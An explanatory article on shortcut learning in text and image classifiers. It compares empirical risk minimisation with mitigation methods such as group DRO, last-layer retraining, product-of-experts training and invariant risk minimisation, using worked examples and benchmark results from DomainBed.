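# Do methods that avoid spurious correlations beat empirical risk minimisation out of distribution?

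## What is being compared, and what counts as an improvement?

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. The ordinary way to train one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all training examples. Models trained this way often rely on a spurious correlation, or shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers have proposed many mitigation methods, which change the training procedure or adjust the model afterwards to reduce this reliance. Whether these methods also make a classifier more accurate than ERM does on data from other sources is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on which measure is used.

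### ERM and shortcuts

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. A model f has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ assigns a larger number to a worse prediction. ERM selects the parameters

θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation gives every training example the same weight. Using a feature that predicts the right label in most examples therefore lowers the average loss, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the task.

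Natural language inference (NLI) is a well-documented case. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. In the best-known datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

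Adding a negation is a quick way to write a false sentence, and enough workers did this that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. To test how well such cues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly on SNLI, a large NLI dataset, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. SNLI is still in use, and models can still learn these cues from it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the top contradiction features of a hypothesis-only model are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

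Classifiers can also learn shortcuts in sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a classifier to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with the largest weights. The positive words included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "Spielberg", because critics tend to like Steven Spielberg's films, although the name expresses no opinion. Among the negative words, the name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal had a larger weight than "failure".

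"Enjoyable" is a core feature, meaning one whose relation to the label holds across the distributions of interest. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, make this definition precise by fixing the set of distributions that the classifier might encounter and finding the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over that set. The features this classifier uses are core, and the rest are spurious. Wang and Culotta relied on meaning instead, with two annotators judging whether a word ought to help determine the label, all else being equal. The two definitions can classify the same word differently. "Spielberg" is spurious when judged by meaning, but it may well keep predicting good reviews on another film site, where people are reviewing the same films.

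Ordinary testing does not reveal whether a model relies on core features or shortcuts, because in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data) is high in both cases. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner. The network learned the positions and did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

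### Groups and shifts

To make the reliance visible, researchers sort examples into groups, usually one for each combination of a label with the presence or absence of the shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides MultiNLI, an NLI dataset with several genres of English, into six groups: the three labels, each with and without a negation word in the hypothesis. Of the 206,175 training examples, only 1,521 are entailments with a negation word. These examples are conflicting, meaning that following the shortcut gives the wrong label. A contradiction that contains "never" is aligned, because the shortcut gives the right label. In the sentiment case, a positive sentence that mentions Spielberg is aligned, and a negative sentence that mentions him is conflicting.

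A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, distinguishes two types. In a subpopulation shift, the test data contain the same kinds of example as the training data but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the test data come from domains that were absent in training, such as a new hospital or a new set of cameras. When a shortcut weakens and nothing else changes, examples that conflict with it become more common, which is a subpopulation shift. A new source of text can bring new topics and vocabulary whether or not it also weakens the shortcut.

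### Three yardsticks

Papers on shortcuts report three kinds of result, often under the same heading of "robustness" or "generalisation".

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually measured on held-out data from the training source. Sagawa and colleagues noted that, across all test distributions made by mixing the groups in different proportions, the highest expected loss equals the loss on the single worst group. Changing the proportions therefore cannot push accuracy below worst-group accuracy, as long as the examples inside each group stay the same. Accuracy on a particular mixture may be much higher. Their method trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With BERT models on MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) still defines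 the aim of learning as the highest worst-group accuracy.

A challenge set is a test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the standard challenge set for NLI. It targets, among others, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but the rule predicts that it does. In the MultiNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time there. They generated HANS from templates, half supporting the rule and half contradicting it, so on HANS the rule is right exactly 50% of the time. All four models they tested, including BERT, scored below 10% on most of the cases where the rule misleads. These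 scores are strong evidence that the models rely on the shortcut, but they don't show how often such sentences turn up in text that people write for other purposes.

The remaining yardstick is accuracy on other naturally collected datasets, which is closest to what someone deploying a classifier would want to know. MultiNLI includes a mild version of this test. As *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) explains, the corpus covers ten genres, but only five appear in the training set, and a "mismatched" test set contains the other five. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on the familiar genres and 52.3% on the unfamiliar ones, against about 35% for guessing the most common label. The cues it used were almost as predictive in the new genres, presumably because the same procedure for writing hypotheses produced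 both test sets.

Strictly, a challenge set and a new natural dataset both measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, since both differ from the training distribution, but gains over ERM can be much larger on the challenge set. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, used all three yardsticks and put the challenge set HANS in a column headed "OOD". Three earlier mitigation methods beat ERM on HANS by 7.5 to 10 points. On GLUE-X, a suite of out-of-domain tests, the same methods beat ERM by 0.2 to 1.5 points on NLI and by 0.1 to 0.6 points on average over six tasks. The paper's new method had larger gains on both, at 13.2 points on HANS and 3.1 on the GLUE-X average.

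A paper's stated goal can also differ from what it measures. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) states its goal as good generalisation to a test distribution where the spurious correlation is weaker or inverted, but it measures worst-group accuracy. A small calculation shows why worst-group accuracy cannot substitute for performance on that distribution.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and every example carries two cues. One cue, the core feature, points to the right label 80% of the time in every dataset. The other, the shortcut, does so 95% of the time in the training data. Given the label, the two cues are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study the same construction, which they call two-bit environments, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*

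By Bayes' rule, a cue that is right with probability r adds ln(r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds of the label it points to. This is ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4, or about 1.39, for the core feature and ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, for the shortcut. When the cues disagree, the shortcut outweighs the core feature, so the classifier with the lowest average error follows the shortcut. Out of 100 training examples, the cues disagree on 23, and the shortcut is right on 19 of those and the core feature on 4.

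The classifier with the lowest average error, which ERM aims to find, therefore always follows the shortcut. Its in-distribution accuracy is 95%, compared with 80% for a classifier that uses only the core feature. If the shortcut gives the correct label for a fraction p of the test data, the ERM classifier's accuracy is p, while the core-only classifier's accuracy stays at 80%.

| Shortcut reliability at test (p) | ERM accuracy | Core-only accuracy | Effect of avoiding the shortcut | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, core-only |
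|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (as in training) | 95% | 80% | −15 points | 0% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 80% | −10 points | 0% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.50 (uninformative) | 50% | 80% | +30 points | 0% | 80% |
| 0.05 (reversed) | 5% | 80% | +75 points | 0% | 80% |

Avoiding the shortcut improves accuracy only when p falls below 0.8, the reliability of the core feature. At p = 0.9, conflicting examples are twice as common as in training, but avoiding the shortcut still lowers accuracy by 10 points.

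The worst-group columns do not change with p, because worst-group accuracy ignores group size, provided that the test data contain some conflicting examples. There are four groups, one for each pairing of a label with a value of the shortcut. The ERM classifier gets everything right in the two aligned groups and everything wrong in the two conflicting ones, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The core-only classifier scores 80% in all four, because the errors of the core feature are independent of the shortcut. At p = 0.9, switching from the ERM classifier to the core-only one raises worst-group accuracy by 80 points but lowers OOD accuracy by 10, so a worst-group gain does not imply an OOD gain.

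Real models are less extreme. ERM does not rely entirely on shortcuts (worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66%, not 0%), and mitigation methods seldom remove a shortcut altogether. The same arithmetic still applies. If a method loses a points of accuracy on aligned examples and gains b points on conflicting ones, test accuracy changes by (1 − p)b − pa, which is positive only when p is below b/(a + b). With a = 20 and b = 80, this threshold is 0.8, as in the example. A method that loses 2 points and gains 10 breaks even at about 0.83.

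Wang and Culotta found this trade-off in real reviews when they removed spurious-looking words one by one from classifiers for film reviews and Kindle book reviews. The area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance, rose on conflicting sentences by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for book reviews. On aligned sentences it fell by about 20 points for both. Aligned sentences were more numerous, and overall performance gradually declined. A medical study gives an example of the other end of the table. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), gains over ERM became significant only when the researchers made the spurious correlation extreme and then flipped it at test time.

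The example depends on two assumptions, and changing either one changes the conclusion. The first is that the shortcut is the stronger cue. Kamath and colleagues also work through a case where the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut only 75% to 80%. ERM's confidence is then inaccurate, but it makes the same yes-or-no predictions as a classifier that uses only the core feature, so avoiding the shortcut cannot improve accuracy.

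The other assumption is that the core feature is imperfect. If it were always right, a core-only classifier would score 100% everywhere, and avoiding the shortcut could never lower accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments on images, that ERM can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature determines the label completely. Photographs of animals are plausibly close to this case, since a cow's shape is enough to identify it as a cow, but text often is not. Annotators of MultiNLI sometimes failed to agree on any label, and Sagawa and colleagues dropped those examples from their data. The break-even point also depends on how reliably the model can extract the core feature, and the model may be much less reliable than a careful reader.

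## How do the methods try to stop a model using a shortcut?

The main mitigation methods all change the calculation that leads ERM to follow a shortcut, and they all need some information about the shortcut to do so. Group reweighting needs a group label on every training example, while invariant risk minimisation needs only a division of the data into suitable sources. The difference matters in practice, because nobody can label a shortcut without first knowing that it exists. (Some methods guess the groups instead, which brings problems of its own.)

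### Reweighting and resampling by group

The simplest remedy keeps the ERM objective but gives the examples unequal weights. Suppose that each of the n training examples has a group label, that there are m groups, and that group g contains n_g examples. Multiplying the loss of each example in group g by

w_g = n / (m · n_g)

gives every group the same total weight, however small it is. In MultiNLI, the 1,521 entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the training examples. With six groups, each of these examples gets a weight of about 22.6, and together they account for a sixth of the total weight.

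In the worked example, equal group weights make the shortcut right half the time in the weighted data. Its contribution to the log-odds falls from ln 19 to zero (ln 1), while the core feature still contributes ln 4. The classifier with the lowest weighted loss therefore follows the core feature, so reweighting completely solves the problem in this idealised case.

Resampling has the same effect on average. At each training step, it picks a group at random, with equal probability, and then picks an example from that group. A cruder version, subsampling, discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On MultiNLI this would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples, or about 4%. Some researchers also reweight by label alone, which needs no information about the shortcut. But the three labels in MultiNLI are already about equally common, so label weights change little.

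Reweighting is less effective for large neural networks because they can fit every training example, and once all the losses are close to zero, multiplying some of them by 22.6 has almost no effect. Fixed weights also don't adjust for how difficult each group is. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled the six MultiNLI groups equally, worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than with ERM, apparently because equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

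### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also needs a group label on every training example, but it adjusts the weights during training. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, the objective is

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

An equivalent form introduces a weight q_g for each group, with the weights non-negative and summing to 1:

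min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

The two are equivalent because, as noted earlier, the worst mixture of groups is the worst group alone. The second form is more useful for training, since the weights can change gradually. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm repeats four operations:

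1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Update the model's parameters on that example, with a step proportional to q_g.

As an example, two groups, aligned and conflicting, start with weights of 0.5 each, and η_q is 0.1. If the first draw is a conflicting example with a loss of 2.0, its group's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.2) = 0.611. Dividing by the new sum of the weights, 1.111, gives 0.55 for the conflicting group and 0.45 for the aligned one. If the next draw is an aligned example with a loss of 0.1, the weights change only slightly, to 0.547 and 0.453. If the losses stayed at these values, ten draws from each group would bring the conflicting group's weight to 0.87. In practice, the extra weight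 makes the model improve on conflicting examples, so their loss falls, and the weights stop drifting once the two losses are equal.

Fixed weights can't always achieve the same result as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, but a neural network's loss isn't convex. They give a non-convex counterexample with one parameter and two data points. A compromise value of the parameter keeps the loss on both points at or below 0.6, but any weighted average of the two losses is lowest at a value that fits one point well and leaves a loss of 1.0 on the other. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

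Like reweighting, group DRO also needs some training loss to work with. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI until it fitted the data, group DRO reached 99.0% accuracy on the worst group in training but only 66.4% in testing, about the same as ERM. Once every group's training loss is near zero, so is the largest, and the objective is about the same for good and bad models. The improvement to 77.7% reported earlier came from stopping training early, before the model fitted all the data. For image models, a much stronger penalty on large parameters had a similar effect.

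A model can also memorise the few dozen examples in a small group without learning anything that carries over to new ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, photographs of land birds and water birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds so that the background becomes a shortcut. The smallest group has 56 images and the largest has 3,498. With C = 2, the value that worked best on this dataset, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's, so training concentrates on the small group for longer.

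The group DRO objective, like worst-group accuracy, accounts for changes in the proportions of the groups but not for changes within a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, expect changes within a group to be worst for small groups, whose few training examples may represent them poorly. For example, negative reviews that mention Spielberg would form one group, whether they review his films or a kitchen appliance. If all the training examples in that group are reviews of his films, group DRO offers no guarantee for the appliance reviews.

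### Retraining only the last layer

Both methods so far change how the whole network is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary. A typical classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which multiplies those numbers by weights and adds them up into a score for each label. They argue that ERM usually learns the core features well enough, and that the main fault is in the last layer, which gives too much weight to the shortcut.

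Their evidence comes from changing the images without retraining the network. An ERM model trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds. Even when the training data contained no conflicting examples, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% on ordinary images to 94% on grey ones, so the network must have learned a good deal about birds that it wasn't using.

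Deep feature reweighting (DFR) builds on this observation:

1. Train the network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take a smaller held-out set that does have group labels. Keep every example of its smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others.
3. Compute the features of these examples and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty (ℓ₁) that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
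4. Repeat the fit on ten different balanced selections and average the resulting weights.

The shortcut no longer predicts the label in the balanced data, so using it would do little to reduce the new layer's training error. Subsampling works on the same principle, but here only a few thousand weights are learned from the small balanced set, and the feature extractor still benefits from all the training data. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data worked much better than reusing the training data. This is probably because the network has already fitted the training examples, including the conflicting ones, so their features make the task look easier than it is on new data.

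*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, to test what group DRO changes inside the network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. The differences after retraining were similarly small on the paper's other datasets, which included MultiNLI. Group DRO therefore seems to help mostly by weighting features better rather than learning better ones.

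DFR can only reweight features that are still present at the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten digit, the shortcut, above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could not recover the core feature well from the network. They recovered it better when the correlation was 99%, or when the core feature was simpler. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) also found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they fit the new classifier to features from all layers.

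Removing a shortcut also doesn't address other differences between datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image model on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. Accuracy improved on test images with unfamiliar backgrounds and fell slightly on the original images, where the background helped identify the object. The gain was small on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of the same kinds of objects. They attribute this to ImageNet-R differing from the training images mainly in ways other than background.

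### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

Group labels are easy to assign when the shortcut is a negation word, but harder to define when it is a vaguer pattern, such as everything in a hypothesis that gives away the correct label. Another family of methods replaces group labels with a second, deliberately weak model that is given only the shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) both use this approach. For clues in the hypothesis, the weak model is given the hypothesis without the premise. For the word-overlap rule that HANS targets, its inputs include measures of how many words the two sentences share. The researcher must therefore know what the shortcut is, but doesn't have to label any examples for it.

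The basic version is a product of experts. For each example, the weak model gives a probability b_k to each label k, and the main model gives a probability p_k. Training multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

c_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j.

The loss is −ln c_y, where y is the correct label, and it is used to train only the main model. At test time, the main model predicts without the weak model.

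As in the worked example, multiplying the two models' predictions assumes that the two cues are independent given the label, so their log-odds add. The weak model already supplies the shortcut's ln 19, so the combined prediction is best when the main model supplies only the core feature's ln 4. If the main model also used the shortcut, the combined prediction would count it twice and be far too confident whenever the shortcut was wrong.

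A product of experts changes the size of the gradient that each example gives the main model during training. Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the weak model gives 5% to entailment, 5% to neutral and 90% to contradiction. The main model has just started training and gives a third to each label. In ordinary training, the gradient raises the correct label's score with a strength of 1 − p_y, where p_y is the main model's probability for that label. This is 0.67 whichever label is correct. In a product of experts the strength is 1 − c_y, where c_y is the two models' combined probability for the correct label. Because the main model's probabilities are still equal, c is the same as the weak model's prediction. The strength is therefore 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 if the correct label is contradiction, less than a sixth of the ordinary value, and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 if it is entailment.

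Two simpler methods multiply the ordinary loss by a factor that depends on the weak model. Clark and colleagues use 1 − b_y as a baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues propose the debiased focal loss, which uses (1 − b_y)^γ, with γ = 2 in their experiments. The table compares the strength of the gradient on the correct label's score at this first step.

| Example | b_y | ERM | Product of experts | Factor 1 − b_y | Debiased focal loss |
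|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: contradiction with "not" | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut gives no information | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Conflicting: entailment with "not" | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

All three alternatives nearly ignore the aligned example. Only the product of experts treats the uninformative example exactly as ERM does, and only it raises the gradient on the conflicting example above its value under ERM.

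Clark and colleagues train the weak model first and then keep it fixed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models together, and block the weak model's gradients from any part that the two share so that the main model doesn't learn the shortcut through it. They also handle several known shortcuts by multiplying in one weak model for each. The main model can still use a shortcut that nobody has listed, however, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *MiMu* that removing one shortcut can make a model rely more heavily on a stronger one.

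Clark and colleagues built artificial versions of MultiNLI to find out when each method fails. In one, they added a token to the hypothesis that almost always ruled out one label and left the other two equally likely. The weak model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the factor 1 − b_y was about 0.5 throughout and reweighting changed nothing. The product of experts still worked because it uses the weak model's probabilities for all the labels, not only the correct one.

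The product fails when its independence assumption is false. In another version of the data, one token usually indicated the label, and a second token showed whether the first was reliable. The weak model saw only the first token. When the second token showed that the first was random, the main model could predict the weak model's mistake, and it learned to offset it. At test time the weak model was removed, but the main model still made this correction. As a result, it was biased against the shortcut instead of relying on it. It gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the first token would have given it 33%.

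In Clark and colleagues' solution, the learned mixin, the main model learns how much weight to give the weak model on each example. This weight is a non-negative number g(x), which multiplies ln b_k before the predictions are combined. On the same data, g(x) fell to zero when the first token was unreliable, and the indicated label received 34.5%. But the model can also set g(x) to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which reduces the method to ERM. An extra penalty discourages this, but its strength needs tuning. Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data, so they chose the strength on the test set, which they described as an important caveat to their results.

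### Confidence regularisation

All these methods gain robustness by making the model learn less from aligned examples, which are most of the data. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) argues that this is why in-distribution accuracy tends to fall. It proposes confidence regularisation instead, which keeps every example at full weight and changes the model's training target.

It uses three models. A weak model measures how well the shortcut alone predicts each example. A "teacher", trained by ERM, gives a probability t_k to each label. The main model, which has the same architecture as the teacher, then learns to reproduce a flattened version of the teacher's probabilities:

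s_k = t_k^(1−β) / Σ_j t_j^(1−β),

where β is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. When β is close to 0 the teacher's probabilities stay as they are, and when β is close to 1 they become almost equal.

In the earlier example of the contradiction with "not", β is 0.9, so the exponent is 0.1. If the teacher gives 2% to entailment, 3% to neutral and 95% to contradiction, the new targets are about 28%, 30% and 42%. Contradiction is still the most likely label, so the model still learns the right answer from this example but no longer learns to be certain of it. For a conflicting example with β = 0.05, a teacher's probability of 95% for the correct label drops only to about 94%.

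The formula never changes the order of the labels, so the main model inherits any mistake the teacher makes. If the teacher followed the shortcut on a conflicting training example, β would be low, and the wrong answer would pass to the main model almost unchanged. Confidence regularisation therefore depends on a teacher that fits the rare conflicting examples in its training data. It has no extra settings to tune, which Utama and colleagues count as an advantage because many challenge sets have no validation data. However, it needs an additional round of training because, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes, the teacher has to be trained before the main model.

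### Invariant risk minimisation

The methods above all require someone to identify the shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method, IRM, that instead looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across parts of the training data, called environments. These might be different sources, periods or places. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, so IRM should discard it even if nobody has thought about backgrounds.

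In its full form, IRM is an optimisation problem with two levels. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which turns them into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every e.

The outer level optimises for accurate predictions, and the inner level requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment. If the features include grass, no single classifier can meet this condition, because the best weight for grass differs between the two countries.

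Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a new optimisation problem for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the prediction directly and w is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative measures whether making all predictions in an environment slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss there. If it would, the fixed classifier is not optimal in that environment, and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

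Arjovsky and colleagues devised a test, Colored MNIST, that shows how the penalty works. The model has to sort handwritten digits into low and high, but some labels are randomly wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. If the two training environments are equally large, colour matches the label 85% of the time across them. ERM would therefore train a model that uses only colour to give the label indicated by the colour a probability of 85%, or log-odds of s = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

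For such a model, the derivative in an environment where the colour is right with frequency r is s(0.85 − r). This is +0.087 in the first environment, where the model is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. The squares add up to 0.015. A model that uses only the shape, with 75% confidence, is calibrated in both environments and has no penalty. Its summed loss is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour model, so ERM selects the colour model. With λ = 100, the penalty adds 1.5 to the colour model's total, which makes the shape model's total the lower of the two.

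The same calculation shows why the environments must differ. If the colour were right 85% of the time in both environments, both derivatives would be zero. Nothing would then offset the colour model's lower loss, so IRM would choose the same model as ERM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting shortcuts of varying strength into book reviews, news articles and film plots. IRM often started to discard the shortcut even when its strength differed only slightly between the two environments, and accuracy on reversed test data tended to rise as the difference grew.

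A random split of one dataset is therefore useless, because the shortcut is equally strong in both halves. Splitting by an arbitrary feature is risky too, since it can create new spurious correlations or make the core feature unstable. If the shape predicted the label correctly 70% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, the penalty would apply to the shape as well. Two environments are often enough in practice, according to Arjovsky and colleagues, but their guarantee is for linear models and requires more environments as the number of input features grows. They could not prove an equivalent result for non-linear models such as neural networks.

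Group DRO can still learn a shortcut if it uses environments as its groups. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture of the two training environments, while the shape is right only 75% of the time, so the model would still follow the colour. To make group DRO avoid it, one would have to define the groups by label and colour, which requires knowing that colour is the problem. IRM can avoid the colour without that knowledge, even for a test environment well outside the range of the training data.

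Choosing λ is still difficult when the shortcut carries some real meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. An ERM model lost 18.6 points of accuracy when the name was misleading. With λ = 100 that loss was only 4.9 points, but overall accuracy on the test reviews fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10 overall accuracy was about the same as with ERM, but the loss from misleading names was still 14.6 points.

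### The methods side by side

The table below lists the information each method needs for training, but tuning a method's settings often requires more. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly all methods in this literature use group-labelled data for tuning, including those that train without it.

| Method | Information needed | Quantity optimised | Shift it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting or resampling | Group label for every training example | Average loss with all groups weighted equally | Groups become equally common |
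| Group DRO | Group label for every training example | Loss of the worst group | Any change in the proportions of the groups |
| DFR | Group labels for a small held-out set | ERM loss, then last-layer loss on balanced data | Groups become equally common |
| Product of experts and related methods | A description of the shortcut, precise enough to build a weak model | Loss of the combined prediction, or loss reweighted by the weak model | A known shortcut stops predicting the label |
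| Confidence regularisation | The same, plus an ERM teacher | Distance from the teacher's flattened probabilities | The same, with in-distribution accuracy preserved |
| IRM | Environments in which the shortcut's strength varies and the core feature's does not | Summed loss plus a penalty for unstable predictions | New environments, including ones where the shortcut reverses |

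## Do they beat ERM on the large multi-dataset benchmarks?

Researchers who introduce a mitigation method usually compare it with ERM on a few datasets, and they have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Large benchmarks give every method the same network, data and tuning effort to remove this advantage. In these comparisons, ERM has mostly been about as accurate as the other methods in new domains. Some methods clearly beat it on worst-group accuracy, but only on certain datasets, and the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers choose the final model.

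### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. The researchers trained on all but one domain, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, group DRO with the domains as its groups, and CORAL, which trains the network to produce features with the same mean and covariance in every domain. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each test domain and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

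Their version of ERM beat the best published results on all four datasets where they made the comparison, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office objects in four styles. They suspected that it did better because of a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. They then trained the rival methods with the same network, tuning and augmentation, and none beat ERM's average by more than one point.

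This held for three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The first uses a validation set drawn from the training domains. The second, leave-one-domain-out, trains several models with each setting, leaving out a different training domain each time, and scores each model on the domain left out. The third is an "oracle" that uses validation data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the oracle a valid benchmark, but it gives an idea of how much results might improve with better selection.

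| Selection rule | ERM, mean of 7 datasets | IRM | Group DRO | Best rival | ERM, Colored MNIST only | IRM, Colored MNIST only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

(MMD, like CORAL, makes the features similarly distributed across domains, but measures the difference in another way.)

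IRM has a large advantage only on Colored MNIST, the dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built to test it, and only with oracle selection. When the test domain is the one with reversed colours, colour still predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains. Selecting models on validation data from those domains would therefore reject any IRM run that had succeeded in discarding colour. With oracle selection, IRM reached 70.2%, not far below the 75% that shape alone allows. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 1.8 points less than ERM even with oracle selection.

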